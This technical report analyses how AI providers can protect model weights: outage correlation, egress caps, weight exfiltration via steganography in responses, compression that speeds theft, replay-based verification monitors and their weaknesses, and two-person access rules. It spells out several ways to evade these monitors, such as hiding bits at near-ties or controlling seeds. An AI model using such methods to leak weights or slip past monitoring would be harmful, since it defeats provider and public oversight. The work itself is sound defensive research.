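The table's weakest assumption is that sites fail independently. If a tenth of each site's downtime comes from faults that affect every site, such as a bad configuration, all three are down together at least 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year, and adding a fourth site would hardly reduce that.

On 25 July, an incompatible configuration disrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT, API and programming tool Codex. Engineers removed it, but an automated system reinstalled it, causing a second outage (OpenAI, 2026). In December 2024, a new monitoring service overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's machines, disrupting all the company's services for more than four hours (OpenAI, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, 2024). Providers can limit such damage by changing one site at a time, as in a rolling update.

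Using several cloud hosts makes outages less correlated, since a network fault at Amazon is unlikely to affect Google. It doesn't prevent outages caused by the AI provider's own mistakes, and it can raise the chance that the weights are stolen. Three sites under one host may share guards, administrators and software. In the extreme case, one break-in opens all three, so if the chance for each site is still 1%, the chance of losing the weights is also 1%, rather than the 2.97% for independent sites. Different hosts bring the total closer to 2.97%, because each has its own staff and flaws. The hosts are also unlikely to be equally secure. If their yearly chances of a break-in are 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the total is 4.45%, most of it from the weakest host.

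This means a provider can't justify a new host on reliability alone. If Anthropic serves Claude from Colossus 1, copies of its weights are in a building that a direct competitor runs, so Habryka's objection about hosting companies applies to that competitor too. None of this makes a single host safer overall, because an administrator system with access to every site is an attractive target and may raise the 1%.

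### How many copies of the weights?

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. A large service still needs many copies, because each inference server, or group of servers that share a model, has to load its own. A service with 200 such groups at each of three sites has 600 copies in memory. The number of separately run sites and the number of people who can reach the weights are better guides to the risk of theft than the number of copies, because machines at the same site share most of their defences. Treating each copy as an independent 1% risk would wrongly put the chance of at least one theft at 99.8%.

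A provider can also improve reliability without storing the weights in more places, by running many copies of its gateways, login systems and traffic routers. These hold no weights, though each copy still needs protection for the keys and customer data that pass through it. Of the eight OpenAI incidents of 2026 described above, four began in login, routing or configuration (20 April, 14 July, 25 July and 3 September), and another copy of the model would probably not have prevented them. Two were capacity shortages, which more machines at an existing site might have solved. Only the 23 July incident involved the loss of a region. These eight are not a random sample, but they suggest that a provider should check its login system before opening another site.

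Regional failures still require a second place to run the model. When a network fault disrupted Claude on 26 and 27 March, Anthropic fixed it by moving the work to healthy infrastructure, according to the incident report that Pingoru (2026) reproduces. At a third site, the provider could store the weights encrypted and keep the key elsewhere until both active sites fail. In the example, the third site would be needed for about 53 minutes a year. Users would have to wait while staff released the key and the servers loaded the model, so the service would still be down for part of those 53 minutes, but there would be no third set of readable weights during the rest of the year.

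## How much do limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights?

Every site that answers customers has readable weights in memory, however few sites the provider uses. An intruder who takes over an inference server can copy the weights but still has to get the copy out. Over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending out a 2-terabyte (TB) model would take 27 minutes. Someone who reads ten pages of the model's text responses a day receives about 30 kilobytes (KB), so the model is as large as a day's text for about 67 million such people.

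An egress limit takes advantage of this difference. If a provider caps outgoing data at roughly what its customers need, a thief must either leak the weights slowly or crowd out the customers and be noticed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The cap therefore works even when a thief exploits software flaws unknown to the provider, as long as the thief can't switch it off. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, nor does it prevent distillation, which needs only the responses.

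### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. It explained that an unusually large flow of data can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. It expected to eventually set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. In its full report on the protections, Anthropic called this control "experimental", whereas many of the others followed established practice. It also said that engineers had to work out how data was leaving their systems to set the limits, which helped them detect and respond to other attacks.

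In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable protections for its weights. The August report still included them, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. None of these documents gives a figure for the egress limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also expects protection to get harder, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at hosts with uneven security. Blocking distillation more effectively also makes stealing the weights more attractive.

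Anthropic regards the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that such isolation was feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under those conditions, mostly to measure how much productivity would be lost. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

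*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, proposes a stricter limit. It keeps the weights in sealed-off parts of an already isolated network and requires hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves each part. A thief who controls a server can rewrite a software limit on that server, but not the limit on a separate hardware device. The draft lets each organisation choose the cap, which should be low enough, given the size of its model, that stealing the weights would take too long to be feasible.

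The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where they are not. It suggests ways to keep the outputs small, such as removing a model's reasoning before the response leaves. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the outgoing data by about 95%.

For a very popular service, the assumption fails. A hundred million users receiving 30 KB each add up to 3 TB a day, more than the 2 TB model. The cap must also allow for peak traffic. If the peak is twice the average, the cap must be set at a rate of 6 TB a day, and on average half of that goes unused. A thief could send the whole model through the unused half in 16 hours without displacing any responses.

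A cap this high helps little unless the provider also ensures that outgoing data belongs to a customer's response. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message that leaves an inference server to match an incoming request, in addition to limiting outgoing data and checking responses for hidden data.

### Calculating the time to steal a model

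Brown and colleagues model a thief who faces such inspection. The thief has taken over the server and can read the weights, but isn't in the building. Software checks that all outgoing traffic has the expected format, so the thief opens customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses to them. Hiding data in innocent text is called steganography. For example, a program might choose between "big" and "large" to send a 0 or a 1. The theft takes this many days:

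T = (model size × compression) ÷ (outgoing data per user per day × users controlled × hidden share)

Compression here means the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so it is 1/16 for 16-fold compression. Brown and colleagues treat the theft as a failure if the provider detects it before the copy is complete. If the chance of detection is p every day,

chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose the model is 2 TB, 100 million users receive 30 KB a day each, and the thief controls 1% of those users and can use 10% of the data they receive for the hidden payload. The thief then gets 1,000,000 × 30 KB × 0.1, or 3 GB a day.

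| Copy | Time to steal | Success with 1% daily detection | Success with 0.1% daily detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 2 TB | 667 days | 0.1% | 51% |
| Compressed 16-fold, 125 GB | 42 days | 66% | 96% |

The delay gives little protection unless somebody is likely to notice the theft. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, a thief who needs nearly two years to copy the uncompressed model has even odds of succeeding, although the copy may be out of date by then. Brown and colleagues use 0.1% in their own example and call the value "highly situational".

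The other inputs are a 3.6 TB model similar to GPT-4, 200,000 accounts out of 100 million, and 32-fold compression. With text responses only, the theft would take 188 days and succeed 83% of the time. Without compression, it would take more than 16 years and succeed about once in 400 attempts.

A thief who controls a given share of a service's users can steal the weights faster if the service is more popular. If the service in the first example had only one million users, and the thief still controlled 1% of them, the theft would take 100 times as long, or 183 years for the uncompressed copy and 11 years for the compressed one.

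The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic announced in February 2026 used about 24,000 fake accounts between them, far fewer than a million. At 30 KB a day each, 24,000 accounts would need nearly five years to receive the compressed copy. But a thief can use fewer, busier accounts. Alibaba's alleged operation peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. If each response were 4 KB and a tenth of it were payload, that traffic would carry out the compressed copy in 104 days. Providers should therefore watch how much data each group of related accounts receives, as well as the number of accounts.

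The fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, because a thief who sends more data each day is presumably easier to catch. If the chance of detection rises in proportion to the data sent, hurrying barely lowers the thief's overall risk, since sending half as much each day for twice as long carries about the same risk. Compression still lowers the risk because it reduces the total amount of data to send.

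### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. Providers often compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work well straight away. A thief can accept much more damage from compression and repair it later on other machines.

The method that Brown and colleagues tested divides each layer's weights into small groups and, for each group, stores only the position of the closest match in a table of typical groups. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the tables and trains the model further to restore its abilities. The researchers tried this on two of Alibaba's open Qwen models and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

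| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Retraining | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 1 billion tokens | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 1 billion tokens | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 1 billion tokens | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 50 million tokens | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 50 million tokens | 70.5% | 61.2% |
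| Qwen2-7B | about 1.5 | 11-fold | 50 million tokens | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The best result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as Qwen2's original training. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights, not the repair. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. With 14-fold compression, the theft in the example takes 48 days and succeeds 62% of the time if the chance of detection is 1% per day.

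The exam score may understate the damage, because the compressed model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. On average, it gave the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that the original did.

The larger Qwen model did much worse, losing 22 points at about 1.5 bits. But the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, so the experiment can't show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more retraining.

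Even so, Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. They estimate that Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. The estimate rests only on the average error in the weights, which stayed very low. They did not run the compressed model on any test, so their work doesn't show whether it would still be useful. This matters because the theft in the example would take four days at 160-fold compression.

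Compression helps a thief less if the provider already runs its model at 8 bits per weight. Compressing to 1.15 bits then shrinks the weights by a factor of only seven, and the 2 TB theft takes 96 days. The thief also has to compress the weights on the compromised server, where the extra computation might attract attention, though working in small pieces would make it less visible.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by training a model with a penalty for similarities between rows of its weights. This increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%, which would add one to four days to the 42-day theft.

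### Making the responses smaller

The provider can also compress responses before they cross the boundary. Text generally compresses better than weights, so this allows a much lower cap. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, put the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. The model predicts each next token, and tokens it rates as more likely take fewer bits to send. On real chat conversations, an ordinary open model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions the researchers tuned to particular topics reduced it to about 10%.

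They measure the original size at about 17 bits per token, already less than plain text takes. By that measure, a user's 30 KB a day would shrink to roughly 1.4 KB, and the service's 3 TB to about 140 GB. A thief using all of the outgoing capacity would then need two weeks to send the 2 TB model, instead of 16 hours. A 16-fold compressed copy would still take only 21 hours to send. Hidden data also looks random and compresses badly, so a response carrying it uses more of the cap than an ordinary one.

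This would make the service less reliable. The two copies of the small model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and inference software often gives slightly different results on different machines. One small mismatch can make the rest of a response unreadable. The provider would also have to pay for the extra computation on every response.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested an extreme version, in which the stronger model, Claude Opus, never sends text across the boundary. A weaker model outside, Claude Haiku, writes a response and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and Opus sends back ten bits. On problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, this corrected between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the benchmark.

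Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On school arithmetic problems, it corrected 23% of its errors with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On algebra, it did slightly better without Opus. Opus was also given the correct answer, which it would not have in a real service. So far, ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for the stronger model's own text.

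### Images, speech and video

All these times are for text. Brown and colleagues also estimated how much data an average user would receive from services that produce other media. The table applies their estimates to the 2 TB model, again assuming that the thief controls one million accounts and uses 10% of the data.

| What an average user receives each day | Data | Uncompressed theft | With 16-fold compression |
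|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 667 days | 42 days |
| The same and one image | 1.5 MB | 13 days | 20 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 25 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

One image takes as much data as 50 days of text, so a provider that adds images to a text service may lose most of the protection from its cap. The video case is hypothetical. The 10% hidden share comes from research on text, and the researchers think it could be higher for images, sound and video.

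One suggested remedy is to separate the language model from the machines that assemble the final output. The language model sends a short description or script across the capped boundary, and another model outside turns it into a picture or speech. The cap on the language model can then stay at the level set for text. The image and speech models would have less protection, but they may be less valuable. This doesn't suit a single large model that produces speech directly, because the bulky output then comes from the machine that holds the most valuable weights.

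### Large transfers that are legitimate

Providers sometimes have to move the weights, for instance to install a new version at another site. Under a cap of 140 GB a day, sending 2 TB would take about two weeks even if customers received nothing. Staff could lift the cap for the transfer, but a thief who gained the same authority, or waited for the transfer to begin, could also send data without the cap. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as further work, but did not mention egress limits specifically.

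Thiergart and colleagues would allow no such exception. Under the SL5 draft, any transfer too large for the cap must go on encrypted physical drives. This is manageable for a new model every few months, but it is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange corrections to the weights. A full set of corrections has one number for each weight, so it can be as large as the model. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible under its rules. It tentatively suggests carrying the corrections between sites once a day, but leaves the problem as an open question.

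Spare capacity also weakens the cap. If a provider wants either of its two sites to be able to carry the full load alone, each site's cap must allow twice what the site normally sends. Because the sites hold identical copies of the weights, a thief who has broken into both can also take half from each.

A cap on outgoing data can cause an outage. If it allows 50% more than normal traffic and demand doubles after a product launch, the service can send only three-quarters of its responses. Engineers could raise a software limit in minutes, and a thief with their access could do the same. A hardware limit takes longer to change, which makes it safer against theft but also delays engineers during an outage.

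### Scrambling and marking the weights

Because a slow theft takes weeks, a provider could try to make sure that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed doing this by having the server regularly change some of the weights in ways that cancel out. For example, the server could multiply one matrix by a rotation and a related matrix by the rotation's inverse, which would leave the model's responses the same.

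Brown and colleagues found a way around this defence. A thief can convert the pieces to a common form using singular value decomposition, the calculation that Carlini and colleagues used to find a model's width. After this, one layer of a Qwen model needed only tens of training steps to work again inside a smaller model. Converting every layer and then repairing the whole model at once appeared to be much harder, so the defence might still delay a thief.

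If the weights leak, a forensic watermark, which is a signature hidden in the weights, can help the provider find out where they came from. Brown and colleagues encoded the time and place of a copy, such as its data centre or server, in 128 bits. They added an error-correcting code and embedded the result by making very small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on one processor, so a provider could give every server its own mark without slowing customers' requests.

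The researchers could still read all 128 bits of the signature after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The training was also very light compared with their own method of theft, in which the thief compresses the weights to about a fourteenth of their size and then retrains the model on 1 billion tokens. A signature made of very small changes to the weights may not survive that.

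The provider also needs to examine the suspect model's weights to read the mark. It can do this if the thief publishes them, but not if the thief runs the model privately or offers it only through an API. Reading the mark doesn't get the weights back, but the provider learns which server leaked them and when, so it can look for the intruder there and has evidence for a lawsuit.

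## Can weights hidden in ordinary responses be detected?

A cap on outgoing data slows a thief who hides weights in responses, but it doesn't reveal which responses were altered. Inference verification can help with that by recomputing responses on a trusted machine to check that the claimed model produced them. A model usually draws its tokens at random, but a computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the provider records the seed, the trusted machine can draw the same numbers and work out which token the server should have chosen at every position.

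To send particular data, a thief has to replace some of those prescribed tokens. The altered text may still read well, but it no longer matches the replay.

### Replaying one word

Many inference servers, including vLLM, choose tokens by Gumbel-Max sampling. The model gives every token a score, and the server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the server picks each token with exactly the probability that its score implies.

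Suppose a response so far reads "The storm damaged the" and the model is choosing among three words.

| Next word | Score | Probability | Noise, seed A | Total, seed A | Noise, seed B | Total, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roof | 2.00 | 47% | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| fence | 1.90 | 43% | 0.90 | 2.80 | 0.51 | 2.41 |
| car | 0.50 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Both seeds prescribe "fence", but with seed B it wins by only 0.01. If the trusted machine calculates the score of "roof" as 2.02 instead of 2.00, that word's total becomes 2.42 and the replay prescribes "roof", so the words differ even though the server did nothing wrong. If the server had sent "car", it would have been 2.11 behind the winner, which is much harder to explain as a small error.

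Such errors arise because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The order depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different responses, even though the model was set to always pick its most likely token.

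The trusted machine reads the server's response and calculates, at each position, which token the seed gives after the text so far. It doesn't write its own response for comparison because one different word can change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of the calculated tokens matched the server's. Where the tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates.

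### How much could a thief still hide?

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025) applies this comparison to weight theft. Its threat model assumes a thief who fully controls the inference server and has an outside accomplice who sends prompts and reads the responses. A log that the thief can't alter records every prompt, response and seed. A separate verification server then replays a random sample that the thief can't predict. The threat model excludes physical theft and signals hidden in the timing of responses.

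The paper's main text lets hostile customers set the seed, but an appendix assumes that no attacker can influence it. A provider should enforce the appendix's assumption, because a thief who can pick seeds can look for one whose prescribed tokens already carry the data, and the replay would then match the response.

Rather than staging a theft, the researchers calculated an upper limit on how much data a thief could hide by counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position. If the check accepts only one token, the thief can hide nothing there, and if it accepts two, the choice between them carries at most one bit. Without a check, a free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits.

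The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification left the thief about 0.08 bits per token, less than 0.5% of the capacity available without checks. The paper bases its headline claim that verification slows a theft at least 200-fold on this result.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a thief who used all 16 bits would send gibberish that a much simpler filter could catch. The thief in the previous section could use only 10% of the data. Cutting that to 0.5% would slow the thief roughly 20-fold, which is still enough to stretch the 42-day theft of a compressed model to more than two years.

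The paper also gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²% (0.01%). The plots show the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. The rate is the share of innocent tokens that the check marks as dangerous. At 1%, an innocent 500-token response would contain five false marks on average, and 99% of such responses would contain at least one. At 0.01%, about 5% would contain at least one.

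The paper also gets a unit wrong when it says that a 1-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of daily traffic would take 200 days to steal instead of one. 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the unchecked theft would take eight days. One of the paper's plots assumes a terabyte of text a day, so the researchers almost certainly meant gigabytes. The 200 days are also for an uncompressed copy. With the 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model, the theft would take about two weeks.

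The slowdown also gives a very large service less protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers 200,000 processors, each writing 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, they could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every processor is fully busy and the thief controls every response. It still shows that verification can complement a cap on outgoing data but can't replace it.

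The limit could be too low for a thief who chooses prompts well. Rinberg's team measured ordinary conversations and did not determine how many near-ties a hostile customer could provoke. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model propose tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which would let a thief hide more data in each response.

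### Adding up weak evidence

A provider can't raise an alarm at every mismatch. In the workshop paper *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed 250 innocent responses from each of four models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match, but 41% to 87% of the responses contained at least one mismatch.

The size of the winner's lead is more informative. Roughly 10% to 40% of innocent tokens mismatched when the two highest totals in the replay were within about 0.04 of each other, but fewer than 0.1% did when the totals were more than about 2.2 apart. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore record whether each response contains a mismatch where the winner led by at least a given margin. They use seven margins and, for each one, use 125 trusted responses to calculate a cautious upper limit, q, on how often innocent responses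 contain such a mismatch.

For each margin, the monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After every response it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The number λ controls how much one response can move the score, and the monitor sets it using only earlier responses.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 4. A response with a mismatch multiplies the score by 4.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If 10% of innocent responses contain a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If a thief raises the rate to 50%, each pair of responses multiplies the score by about 2.8 on average, and it passes 200 after about 11 responses.

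The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever holding $200, because with a higher chance the average gambler would come out ahead and the games wouldn't be fair. For the same reason, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Another 0.5% is allowed for the risk that the 125 responses made q too low, which brings the total to 1%. By comparison, an ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate, repeated every day, would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

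The monitor was tested against a thief who doesn't know the seed and one who does. Without the seed, the thief can't tell where the prescribed token has a clear lead, so some changes fall where innocent mismatches are rare. A thief with the seed can change tokens only at near-ties, but this means sending less data.

| Model | Innocent responses with a mismatch | Thief without the seed: median responses before alarm | Thief with the seed: slow leaks caught | Medium leaks caught | Fast leaks caught |
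|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three columns show the share of test runs in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses. The slow leaks carried about 0.01 bits per token or less, and the fast ones 0.03 to 0.05. The monitor caught the thief without the seed in every run and never raised a false alarm.

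Detection failed almost completely against the better-informed thief on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A tiny rounding difference can change which weights they use, which may explain why innocent mismatches were more common in these models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that four models are too few to establish the cause.

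The missed leaks are a bigger danger to small secrets than to weights. At 0.03 bits per token, 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. Leaking the 125 GB compressed model in the previous section at that rate would take about 33 trillion tokens, or around 12 years with a million accounts that each receive ten pages a day.

More trusted responses would probably help. If a type of mismatch never occurs in 125 trusted responses, the method still has to allow for it in up to 5.6% of responses, and it gathers no evidence against a thief who stays below that rate. With 12,500 trusted responses, which a commercial provider could easily collect, the allowance falls to 0.06%.

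The researchers also tested under controlled conditions, running one request at a time, while a busy server handles many together, which is a major source of rounding differences. They built each model's 1,000 test runs by resampling the same 250 responses, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about other traffic. The 1% bound depends on the mathematics and on future traffic resembling the trusted sample.

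Their comparison with *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* is harder to interpret. In their tests, the earlier method raised false alarms in 98% to 100% of innocent runs and never caught the thief without the seed. But that paper only classifies tokens and leaves the provider to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise one at the first token marked dangerous. With 70,000 innocent tokens in a run, even a 0.01% error rate would produce seven false marks, so this rule was bound to cause false alarms. The missed thefts are a more serious criticism, because the earlier method marks a token as dangerous only if the model ranked it low, and this thief used only highly ranked tokens.

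### What does checking cost?

Replaying a response takes less computing than generating it, because a processor can check all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that replay is three to five times as efficient, so replaying every response might add 20% to 33% to the provider's computing.

Checking a random sample takes far less work than checking every response. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, according to Rinberg's team, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including 100. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample is 0.0025% of them.

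However, a monitor may sample an altered response without recognising it. Suppose half of the altered responses contain a suspicious mismatch, compared with 10% of innocent ones. If a thief alters one response in 100, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%, which could stay below the monitor's cautious limit indefinitely. The monitor works much better if the provider groups responses so that the altered ones fall together, for example by server or by customer. Rinberg's team says that no single grouping works against every thief.

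Each group needs its own monitor, and the risks of a false alarm add up across groups. For the 600 server groups in the earlier example, the provider could keep the bound on the overall risk at 1% by raising the alarm threshold from 200 to 120,000, if all the groups can share one calibration. Because the evidence multiplies with each response, the higher threshold only about doubles the wait, from 11 responses to 23 in the example above.

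The verification server also enlarges the attack surface because it holds another readable copy of the weights. But it needs to send little more than verdicts, so the provider can limit its outgoing data far more tightly than a customer-facing server's. The log is harder to shrink because it contains customers' prompts. Rinberg's team suggests counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms, so that staff look at an account only when its count is high.

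### Recalibration after updates

The 1% bound holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts stay the same as during calibration. A new version of the server software can change the order of additions and make honest responses look suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on two inference programs with the same settings. The replays differed about as much as when the team deliberately stored the model's intermediate results at lower precision. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that its method also flagged honest models as malicious when they were compressed to 4 bits and the trusted copy was uncompressed.

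The provider therefore has to recalibrate after each update that affects the calculation. This takes little computing, since a server producing five responses a second, as in the earlier overload example, could produce 250 in under a minute. Making sure the server is clean at that moment is harder, because if malware arrived with the update, the calibration would treat its changes as normal. Calibrating on a separate trusted machine with the same hardware avoids this, but an urgent patch leaves less time to inspect the code first. During a rolling update, the provider also needs separate limits for the old and new versions.

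A more thorough solution is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* helped popularise a way to keep results the same on fixed hardware, however many requests the server handles together. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, DeepSeek released software of this kind in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) instead describes a method that leaves the server at full speed and records enough about each calculation to reproduce its rounding errors. The replay worked across several types of Nvidia processor.

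With exact replay, a single mismatch is enough to raise an alarm, and a thief can no longer hide data in the choice of tokens. The provider still needs trusted logs, seeds that the thief can't choose and a clean machine for the replay. A thief could also still hide data in the timing of responses.

### What should an alarm do to live traffic?

Under the strictest policy, the provider would hold every response until it passed the check and regenerate any that failed. This would end streaming, so customers could no longer read a response as it was generated. If the check required a perfect match, it would also reject 41% to 87% of innocent responses from the models in the table, unless the provider had made replay exact.

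Checking a sample of responses after delivery keeps the service fast, but some data will leak before the leak is detected. This is usually tolerable for weights, because a few hundred responses carry a negligible part of the model. If an encryption key leaks, however, the only remedy is to replace it.

Rinberg's team suggests reducing the output of the accounts or machines involved, isolating servers that repeatedly produce suspicious responses, and letting staff contact the customers. Isolating a server is the best automatic response. If one of 600 groups stops taking requests, the service loses under 0.2% of its capacity, and investigators can examine the machine before anyone restarts it. Cutting off the customer instead would punish an honest person if the server was at fault, and a thief could move to another account.

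Hostile customers could try to exploit this policy by deliberately sending prompts that produce many near-ties, which the 1% bound doesn't cover. This might make honest servers look compromised and drive them out of service one by one. The provider could replay a fixed set of its own prompts on a second server before isolating it. Automatic isolation also needs a limit on how many machines it can remove, and whether an alarm should ever stop the whole service is a separate decision.

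Many alarms will probably be caused by bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that stopped the server from choosing the most likely tokens. Some English prompts received responses with Thai or Chinese characters, and the fault went undetected for weeks. In their tests, the method could detect a simulated bug that affected only 1% of tokens. A server with such a fault is reachable but gives wrong answers, so it is right to take it out of service even if nobody has broken in.

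## How can a service be protected from the people who run it?

When a monitor takes a suspicious server out of service, an engineer usually has to log in to find out what went wrong. With the same login, the engineer may be able to copy the weights or read the prompts in memory. Stealing the weights mainly harms the provider, and possibly the public if the model is dangerous. Reading conversations harms the customers, and so does altering the service's answers, for instance by adding a hidden instruction to recommend one company's products.

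The problems also differ in how much data is involved. An egress limit slows the theft of weights because the files are so large, but it doesn't stop an engineer from using a phone to photograph a patient's question about a diagnosis, which fits on one screen.

### Why on-call engineers have broad access

On-call engineers have to respond whenever the service fails. Nobody knows in advance which part will break, so providers tend to give these engineers access to nearly everything.

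Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's system for running AI requests from iPhones and other devices, warns about the access administrators use during outages. They often open a remote shell, which lets them run almost any command on the server. A provider can control who opens the shell, but limiting what they do with it is very hard. Honest engineers can also leak data by accident. Someone backing up a failing server may copy customers' data along with everything else, and a load balancer that decrypts traffic may record thousands of requests during troubleshooting. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

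### Making one person insufficient

Anthropic requires any employee who needs access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Having access expire matters as much as involving a second person. If 40 engineers have permanent access, a thief could use their accounts to reach the weights during 350,400 account-hours a year (40 × 8,760). If the engineers instead make 200 two-hour requests a year between them, the total is 400 account-hours, about 0.1% as many. A thief who takes over an engineer's account at a random moment will almost certainly have to request access, and somebody else will see the request.

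The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also require one of the two people to have the highest of its five levels of staff clearance. One reason it gives for the two-person rule is that private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. The two people could still conspire, so the draft includes standard US government advice to rotate the duty. It also suggests splitting the decryption key. For example, the provider can choose two random-looking numbers that add up to the key and give one to each person. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, so a corrupt administrator can't get around the rule just by switching off the approval software.

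An engineer could avoid the approval process by changing the software that handles the weights. Anthropic therefore requires a cryptographic signature on every change to its most sensitive code, and extra reviews for some changes. A signature shows whose key approved the change. But a thief who controls an engineer's laptop may be able to sign too, so the review is the stronger protection.

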